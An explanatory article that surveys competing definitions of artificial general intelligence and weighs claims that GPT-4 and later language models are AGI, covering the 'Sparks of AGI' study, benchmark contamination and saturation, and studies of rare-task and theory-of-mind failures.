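# Claims that language models show early or achieved artificial general intelligence

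## What AGI means and what a claim of AGI asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. People who use the term disagree about what such a system must match, how well, and how much it must be able to do on its own. Language models are systems that learn to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and use tools. Since 2023, researchers, essayists and company executives have said that particular language models are early forms of AGI or are already AGI. Others have examined the same models and disagreed.

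Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The paper drew little notice. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase while working on a book with Ben Goertzel and others. They wanted a name for programs that could handle many kinds of problems, because the machine-learning systems of the time could each do only one thing.

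The "general" in AGI originally referred to breadth, separate from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, while the first large language models could attempt almost any task, though clumsily. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, draws this contrast and finds that people have since conflated the two ideas, so that many now use AGI to mean a machine that surpasses humans.

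### Four definitions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, covering OpenAI's release of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, split this definition into two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every action. A system that only matched human workers would not qualify, because the definition says "outperform". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI. Reporters who wanted a standard for judging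 Astra still used the Charter's definition.

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. Their definition of AGI depends almost entirely on how a system learns, rather than on what it can already do. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It also defines intelligence more formally as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how hard it is to get from that practice to the new tasks.

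ARC Prize uses this definition because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after two hundred. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but under ARC Prize's definition the second is far more intelligent. Under that definition, no list of accomplishments proves AGI. The evidence has to come from tasks that are new to the system, with a record of how much practice it needed for each. In 2024 ARC Prize listed the economic definition under the words "Consensus but wrong".

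*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the theory, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and gives each a weight of 10%, with a total of 100% counting as AGI. Because the weights are equal, strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, so a system that stored nothing new could not score above 90%. The target is human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", so specialised job skills and physical skills do not count.

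In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind that included Legg, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid that sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people at a task, and generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches that performance.

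| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowd work such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
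| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, StockFish | none yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its written English is compared with that of people fluent in English. For a general rating, a system must reach the level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The group proposed no test and did not specify the tasks or the exact share required, which they expected to be very high but probably below 100%.

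The grid is useful for showing how far apart other people's thresholds lie. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant, and they put the Charter's threshold two levels higher, at about level 4. They also objected to the Charter because some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and because measuring economic value seems to require deploying the system. A machine able to do most jobs would therefore not qualify if the law barred it from them.

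### One model, several verdicts

Take GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as it stood that year.

The Charter's autonomy requirement alone rules out GPT-4 as AGI. GPT-4 replied when a user wrote to it and then waited for the next message. Morris and colleagues, who also drew up a scale of autonomy, matched emerging AGI with the role of a consultant, which does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. The fully autonomous agent is three steps higher on that scale, and they thought none existed yet.

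GPT-4 also falls short of ARC Prize's definition, but for a different reason. It was what the foundation calls a base model, which does not go through a separate reasoning stage before answering a question. The foundation holds that such models can only recall patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. It reports that as late as March 2026 the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles take a person about 30 seconds each. Readers may doubt the foundation's explanation because it comes from the people who designed both the definition and the test, but the poor scores don't depend on that explanation.

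Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27%, with no points for on-the-spot reasoning or for storing new memories. GPT-5, two years later, scored 57%. This is the third assessment to find that GPT-4 is not AGI, but it also measures how far short the model falls.

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, through which OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, as "Emerging AGI". They judged the chatbots of the day competent at short essays and simple coding, but no more than emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Whether the rating means that ChatGPT was AGI depends on how one reads the label. It includes the term AGI, but the next level up fits the usual meaning of the term, and they placed no system there.

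Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in an October 2023 essay that language models had already achieved AGI. They considered generality the key property, and said that models able to discuss a vast range of subjects in several languages already had it. Morris and colleagues replied that generality must come with performance, so a model that writes code or does mathematics without reliably getting it right is not yet general enough.

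Hardly any of this depends on disagreement about what GPT-4 could do. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a more formal test of a stylized claim against several kinds of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on levels, psychological profile or learning efficiency. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive because evidence that the systems could replace workers was lacking. On this analysis, the claim sounds strong because it combines an easy measure ("many tasks") with a comparison that sounds demanding ("a well-educated adult"), without adopting the demanding version of the test. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and drew the conclusions,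 and asks others to repeat the work, so it is better read as an illustration than as a finding.

### How much a claim asserts

People who say that AGI is here also differ in how much they are saying. The table gives the main wordings.

| Date | Speaker | Model | Wording | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | researchers at Microsoft | GPT-4 | could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI | quoted by Kahn |
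| October 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2, Claude | "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" | title of their essay |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | none in particular | "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." | quoted by Kahn |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | "Welcome to the AGI era." | press briefing |

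Microsoft's paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* gave the most cautious kind of claim its usual name, "sparks". This claim is hard to refute because it describes GPT-4's general intelligence as incomplete, so finding a task that GPT-4 fails doesn't contradict it. A reason to think that the abilities are of the wrong kind, so that more of them would never add up to AGI, could count against it. Chollet's argument that enough training data can produce skill at a task without general intelligence is one such reason.

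Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a stronger claim, that the most important parts of AGI are here and what is missing is quality. A list of failures does not refute this claim either, because a critic also has to show that something the models lacked, such as reliability or the ability to keep learning, is one of the important parts.

Huang flatly claimed that AGI had been achieved, and such a claim needs a threshold. His was peculiar. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered "now". Headlines reported his answer but left out the question. In September, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that Huang had also called Astra AGI.

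The claim that an AGI era has begun sounds larger than any of these claims but commits the speaker to less, because it is about a period of time, and no test of Astra could show that an era has not started. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Of the arrival of AGI he said, "I think it might be about this model". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a more guarded version from the same briefing, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI.

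Some statements that people often group with AGI claims are about something else. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which was a claim about the company's know-how, not about any existing model. Talk of a "singularity", which several executives took up in 2026, concerns the pace at which machines improve technology. A system could meet any of the four definitions of AGI without setting off a singularity.

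### Tests, and what can go wrong with them

Much of the evidence for and against these claims comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. If its makers have also tested humans, it provides a human baseline.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between systems. ARC Prize's *Results* table shows this on ARC-AGI-1, where models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%.

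Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, so that a correct answer may come from memory. Outsiders can rarely prove it. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of it when testing Google's Gemini 3. In its written reasoning, the model paired digits with colours (3 with green, 6 with magenta) exactly as ARC-AGI does, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. The training data therefore very probably included a lot of ARC-AGI material, though this does not show that the private test items leaked. The foundation suspects that developers instead generate a huge number of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train on the solutions. The test items would then closely resemble the training data without being exact copies.

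A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and switched on compaction, which condenses a long record so that the model can go on working from it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but any model's score depends on both the model and its harness. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 for this reason, 62.7% and 99.9%.

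Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its name or users claim it measures. A benchmark with fresh tasks and a fair harness can still lack it. Morris and colleagues warned that psychological tests designed for people may lack construct validity when given to machines, and this caution applies to the approach Hendrycks and colleagues took two years later. After Astra's near-perfect result on ARC Prize's test, the foundation stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported.

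### Whether the term is fit for use

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up AGI as a goal. They describe six "traps", the first of which is that a shared word makes people believe they share an aim when they do not. They also argue that talk of AGI makes weak science weaker, passes off value judgements as technical ones, lets money and luck determine research goals, postpones the question of which kind of generality people want, and excludes people and disciplines that the results will affect.

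The second trap is the most relevant to claims that AGI has arrived. The team borrows a distinction between confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, and exploratory research, which investigates without one. Because AGI is such a vague target, researchers can present exploratory findings as confirmation, since nobody specified beforehand what would count as evidence against the claim.

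Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether a better definition of AGI would answer their objections. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoided the first trap by separating the disagreements, and they say they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the others. They remain unpersuaded for two main reasons. First, they think AGI appeals as a goal largely because it is a single grand one, while research needs many specific goals. Second, they think "intelligence" and "generality" carry associations that even a careful definition cannot remove, and that interested parties can keep using.

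This argument is about what researchers should aim at. Someone can accept all of it and still ask whether Astra would reach 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a specific question with an answer. The argument does weaken claims that AGI has arrived when they come without a definition, since those claims can't be checked. OpenAI's leaders have come close to conceding this. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch, and Brockman described it at the briefing as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

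Aguilera Briones would keep the term AGI but ask of each definition who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. These questions have had financial stakes. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models did not extend to AGI, and Kahn recounts a report that the companies' 2023 contract defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. For some years, more money depended on that definition than on any other, although it does not explain what intelligence is.

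## Hands-on testing in the “Sparks of AGI” study of GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4, a team at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper about the model. The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who ran the company's Machine Learning Foundations group. The team had spent several months testing an early version of GPT-4 by typing in questions and reading the answers. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who often criticises claims about language models, attacked the paper the day after it came out, quoting what he took to be its core claim, that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". As evidence, the team cited the model's "core mental capabilities (such as reasoning, creativity, and deduction)".

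### Why the team wrote its own questions

Bubeck explained the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast episode from the same month. Machine learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, but he thought the existing ones had become irrelevant for GPT-4. OpenAI had kept the training data secret, so it might include the questions and answers of any published benchmark. To guard against this, Google had hidden a code in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had seen all of BIG-bench. The code proves only that some of the files were in the training data, but that is enough to make the collection unreliable as a test. GPT-4 also did so well on the benchmarks, and on the medical licensing and bar exams, that the scores revealed little about its limits.

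Marking the answers was also difficult. A benchmark might ask a model to write a positive film review and compare it with one written by a person. The comparison would show whether the reviews differed, but not which was better. Bubeck said he had often found GPT-4's answers better than the human ones in such datasets.

The team made up questions whose answers they did not expect to find online and judged GPT-4's replies by reading them. They also held conversations with the model, which Bubeck considered essential. Search engines can also answer hard questions, and nobody calls them intelligent, but GPT-4 could explain, review and discuss its answers. Bubeck found intelligence very hard to define but said "we recognize it when we see it".

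The first version of the paper included a definition of intelligence. According to Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, the team took it from a statement that 52 researchers signed in the Wall Street Journal in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. Bubeck himself said GPT-4 was poor at two of these, planning and learning from experience.

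### What GPT-4 did well

The best-known test was inspired by Bubeck's three-year-old daughter's love of unicorns. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in mathematical documents by writing code for each shape. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew an imperfect but recognisable unicorn, with a head, legs, a tail and a horn. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, since it would be an absurd thing to make, and the team ran further experiments to check that GPT-4 had not copied one. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times report, says that the team then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, and GPT-4 put the horn back.

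The horn test is better evidence than the drawing. GPT-4 could have reproduced a memorised program without linking its lines to the parts of the animal, but to repair a damaged program it had to connect the code with a unicorn, find what was missing and put it in the right place. That makes plain copying an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 may still have assembled the unicorn from pieces, such as TikZ code for other shapes and written descriptions of unicorns. Bubeck would probably have called that understanding. He was impressed because GPT-4 seemed to have the concept of a unicorn, whereas earlier image-recognition systems could label a cat correctly and then fail after a tiny change to the picture. Drawings can't show whether combining familiar pieces in a new way deserves the word "understanding".

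Many of the other prompts were also odd combinations, so it is unlikely that anyone had written the answers before. The team asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three spaced rows and resting the laptop on top to make a flat surface for the next layer. The answer startled the researchers because the problem seemed to need a feel for physical objects, and GPT-4 had never handled any.

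In the scored programming tests, GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. On the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the website that hosted the test. Bubeck thought a headline such as "GPT-4 can be hired as a software engineer at Amazon" would be a little misleading. Companies design such interviews for people and take a good deal for granted about the candidate, such as the ability to remember the next day what happened today, which GPT-4 lacked.

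The team also claimed that GPT-4 had a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In the standard test, a false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the listener has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Bubeck said that he could not distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's, and that he had learned something from its advice after describing an argument with his wife. The anecdote is weak evidence, since GPT-4 could have drawn on the abundant marital advice online. The general claim could be tested properly, and psychologists were already doing so.

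### Where GPT-4 failed

GPT-4 could solve problems from mathematical olympiads and still get a simple addition wrong. Bubeck's favourite example of this weakness was a puzzle about an equation such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588. The model had to change one digit on the left to produce a given new result. To get 858, for example, the 2 in 21 must become a 3, because 31 × 27 is 837, and adding 21 makes 858. A person can't see this from the equation, so they try one digit after another and check the result. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, and it was wrong.

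The team traced this to how a language model produces text, one word at a time, with each word becoming part of the text from which it predicts the next. GPT-4 had no scratch space to test a digit before writing it. Once it had written a wrong digit, it continued from that mistake and made further mistakes in justifying it. The explanation also fits the errors in arithmetic. When the team asked GPT-4 to write out every step of a calculation, its accuracy improved, as expected if later words can build on intermediate results already written. Even then, it often skipped a step.

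Bubeck was less sure that learning by next-word prediction was itself a limitation. He hypothesized that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on text so varied that the only structure able to make sense of it all was intelligence. He supported this with an experiment on two neural networks that learned to solve simultaneous equations. One trained only on equations with three variables and failed when given four or five. The other trained on the same equations and Wikipedia, and it could handle four and five. The varied text seemed to have pushed it towards a more general method. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but the experiment covered only one kind of school algebra, and GPT-4 is far more complex. Bubeck expected researchers to need years, perhaps decades, to find out whether he was right.

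He also called GPT-4's intelligence "lowercase" AGI, a term his interviewer had suggested, because it lacked memory and learning. Every session started from nothing, so a user who had explained a new piece of software had to explain it again the next day. He thought adding both would make it "uppercase" AGI. He did not require AGI to have a body or a will of its own, and he thought it a mistake to require that an intelligence handle every environment or always act optimally, since people do neither. His standard for AGI was therefore much lower than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

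### Objections and replies

Bubeck's team used a version of GPT-4 that was never released to the public. OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Khaleej Times notes that outside experts therefore could not verify the paper's claims. Anyone could still partly check them by giving the same prompts to the public GPT-4. If the weaker model succeeded, that supported the team's observation. But if it failed, outsiders could not tell whether the team had gotten a lucky answer or OpenAI's later training had made the model worse.

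Marcus's main complaint was that OpenAI had revealed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so outsiders could not test whether it was reasoning or recalling what it had seen. He compared the paper to a crank's request for scientific credit based on outputs alone. Bubeck agreed that nobody could rule out contamination, and said this was why he had invented questions. Inventing questions helps, but a new question can still be answered by an old method, and only someone with access to the training data could check whether the method was there. Marcus also passed on a worry from his colleague Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, the unicorn would be useful as a test only briefly, because later models would have trained on other people's attempts at it.

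Bubeck said that a proof of a theorem no human knew how to prove would remove all ambiguity. GPT-4 could not produce one, and in March 2023 he considered it plausible, though not certain, that a later model would.

Other critics objected to the work's informality and to its claims. In the report that Khaleej Times reprinted, Carnegie Mellon University researcher Maarten Sap said the team "literally acknowledge" in their introduction that the approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. University of Illinois professor Talia Ringer told WIRED that the paper showed some interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims", a remark quoted in Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023).

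How much the tests' informality matters depends on the claim. One success shows that GPT-4 can draw a unicorn in code, even though the researchers chose the example. To judge whether it has an ability such as reasoning or deduction, a reader also needs to know how often it fails on similar questions, and a collection of striking answers doesn't show this. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, said GPT-4's humanlike behaviour was "not always consistent".

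Microsoft also had a financial interest, having invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Sap called the paper an example of big companies using the format of research for "PR pitches", and Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of research at Microsoft, said they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and had settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Microsoft's investment is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't make the observations false, and the paper has a section on failures that the team blamed on word-by-word generation.

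Marcus also asked whether a calculator, Siri, or the 1960s chatbot Eliza might count as an early yet incomplete AGI. A calculator is easy to exclude because it does only one thing, whereas Bubeck based his case on GPT-4's ability to deal with any topic a user brought up. Marcus still has a point about the wording, because the team never specified how much an "early" AGI could lack and still be an AGI.

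The 1994 definition also drew criticism for its origins. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist, had drafted the statement it came from in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences in average IQ between racial groups largely to genetics. She had invited 131 researchers to sign, and 48 explicitly refused. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Bubeck about this history, and they report that he and his co-authors quickly removed both the citation and the definition from the paper. Bender and Hanna do not think this solves the problem. In their view, the idea of intelligence as a single quantity by which people or machines can be ranked comes from race science, and a paper about general intelligence still relies on that idea.

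A defender could reply that one can list abilities such as reasoning and planning without believing anything about genes or race, and that the tests of GPT-4 didn't depend on an IQ score. That seems right about the tests, but the removal also left the final paper claiming to have found a form of general intelligence without, as Bender and Hanna point out, a well-sourced account of what general intelligence consists of.

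### The same task in a common and a rare version

A person who can decode a message by moving each letter three places back in the alphabet can also do it with two places. Hands-on testing relies on similar inferences, since a tester who sees one success credits the model with the general method. Six months after the Microsoft paper, McCoy, Yao and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether this inference holds for GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. The title of their paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), is a response to "Sparks" and uses the technical name for next-word prediction. The group credited Bubeck's team with discussing the limits of word-by-word generation, but thought that researchers had neglected these limits when they designed their tests. Most had started from abilities that matter in humans, which was likely to reveal what models share with people and miss weaknesses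 that people don't have.

The Princeton group started instead from the job for which developers train the models, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model would do better on tasks that are common in that text than on equally simple tasks that are rare, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of English. The second prediction is surprising for a task like a cipher, where exactly one answer is correct and its likelihood as English should be irrelevant. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect maximising

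P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the message. For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every sentence but one, so the second should make no difference. But a neural network rarely learns exact zeros, so several wrong sentences keep a little probability, and a fluent, ordinary one can end up more probable than the correct sentence.

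To test the effect of task frequency, the group had GPT-4 decode 100 sentences from a news site, encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The prompt gave the shift and a worked example. GPT-4 got at least half of the sentences right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Those three are the shifts that people write about, since 1 is the textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

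McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Spell a word from a list of words | take first letters | 76% | take second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
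| Sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Put a sentence into a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | an invented variant with a different ending | 13% |

Sorting backwards, which people might also find harder, was not what made reverse alphabetical order difficult for GPT-4. In the group's sample of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber mentions of its reverse by about 150 to 1, whereas ascending and descending order for numbers come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Spelling, which might be a handicap for models that process text in chunks larger than letters, was not the obstacle either, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

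As predicted, GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. The group replaced words in the news sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffled the order, producing strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With the same shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When reversing a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a normal sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

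These results weaken the inference from a single success to a general method. If a tester had tried only shifts of 1 and 3, GPT-4 would have appeared to know how shift ciphers work. The results don't show that GPT-4 was incapable of the rare tasks, and McCoy and colleagues were careful not to say so. They only wanted to compare common tasks with rare ones, so they asked for immediate answers, although they knew that prompting the model to work step by step could raise accuracy substantially. They also used a June 2023 version through OpenAI's API, and noticed that the chat version was much better at reversing words. The unicorn is evidence for GPT-4's ability if Bubeck was right that nobody had drawn one in TikZ before, because it was then a success on a very rare task.

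### False-belief stories with small changes

A similar test of the claim about theory of mind predates the Microsoft paper. Early in 2023, Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests at about the level of nine-year-old children. In February, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed a detail in each of Kosinski's stories and tested them on GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's study. It measured the probability the model assigned to each way of finishing a sentence.

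In one of the original stories Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 finished the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at a probability of 99%, which is right. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. GPT-3.5 correctly gave 98% to the basket as the place where John thinks the cat is. Ullman's changes should have reversed the answers, or at least removed any reason for them:

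| Story | Change | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | the bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| Bag | a friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
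| Cat | the containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| Cat | the cat sits on the containers, in plain view | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Cat | the question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

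The last of these is the most damaging, because the story hardly changes and the question is, if anything, easier. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned that people in such stories look in the old place, and it applied this rule even to the one character who knew the object was no longer there. Meaningless changes to the prompt could also affect its answers. After the transparent bag story, GPT-3.5 correctly completed another sentence about what Sam loves eating with "popcorn", but an accidental double space in the prompt changed the answer to "chocolate".

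Ullman chose his examples by hand, as Bubeck's team did, and gave no failure rate over a large set. He defended this by arguing that if a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and score it 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the method. This argument is good when a system that had learned the method would not make that kind of mistake, as with Mark and the cat. Ullman also declined to publish a program for generating more variations, because he thought developers could train models on its output and the models would then pass without anyone knowing what they had learned.

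Ullman's results are about GPT-3.5, so they don't directly contradict what Bubeck said about GPT-4, and Ullman thought it reasonable to expect that a later model would pass his variations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies of GPT-4. In a 2024 comparison using tests from earlier studies, GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better than people at understanding irony and other non-literal language. That supports Bubeck, but the tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. Other researchers found that GPT-4 passed the original version of a "second-order" story, which is about what one person thinks another person thinks, but sometimes failed when they reworded or altered it.

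It is also unclear why models fail on the altered stories. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story of the transparent bag a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often missed the ordinary inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. Later work covered in *Understanding Large Language Models* found that many of the errors disappear when the story states such inferences explicitly. A model that makes these errors may be able to reason about Sam's beliefs but lack the necessary common knowledge about bags, which would be a less fundamental defect than Ullman supposed.

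### Which failures later models have overcome

Bubeck thought GPT-4's planning problem had to be fixed at the point where the model generates text, with a system that could plan and go back over its mistakes. Reasoning models, which OpenAI and its competitors have sold since 2024, work much like this, writing out a long chain of working before they answer. They no longer fail at ordinary arithmetic or at a puzzle with six digits to try. The gap on ARC-AGI-1 between models with and without this extra stage suggests that the stage accounts for the improvement.

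The same method should work on rare ciphers, because a model that writes out each letter and its replacement doesn't need to have seen the shift before. That would not refute McCoy and colleagues, who claimed only that rare tasks are harder than common ones. Refuting them would require showing that the gap had closed in both score and effort needed. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 itself passed the standard false-belief tests, but reworded versions continued to cause errors.

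Memory and learning have changed least since the study. Developers have mostly put memory outside the model, in the harness, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who explains a new piece of software to such a system may not have to explain it again later, provided the harness kept the explanation. Bubeck's complaint was about the model itself, which in 2023 could permanently learn a new concept only if its developer trained it again.

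## The argument that generality is enough

Bubeck's team had called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI. In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made a bolder claim. Their essay, in the magazine Noema, contains no new experiments. They argued that the language models anyone could already use had the property that matters most for AGI, and then tried to explain why so few people would say so. They didn't number their steps, but there are roughly six:

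1. What makes an AI system an AGI is generality, the ability to take on tasks for which nobody specifically trained it.
2. Earlier AI systems were narrow, and did only the tasks that their engineers had in mind.
3. The leading models of 2023 (ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude) are general in topics, tasks, modalities, languages and instructability.
4. They perform competently across that range.
5. Their flaws are a matter of quality, and the first example of a new kind of machine can be a poor one.
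6. A system's design has no bearing on whether it is an AGI, and neither does the question of whether it is conscious.

Therefore the models of 2023 are AGI, and people will recognise them as its first true examples "decades from now".

### Five kinds of generality

The contrast with older, narrow systems is the least disputed part of the argument. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. SYSTRAN translated text, and Deep Blue played chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also counted systems trained on several tasks as narrow, because they could do only what their engineers had foreseen.

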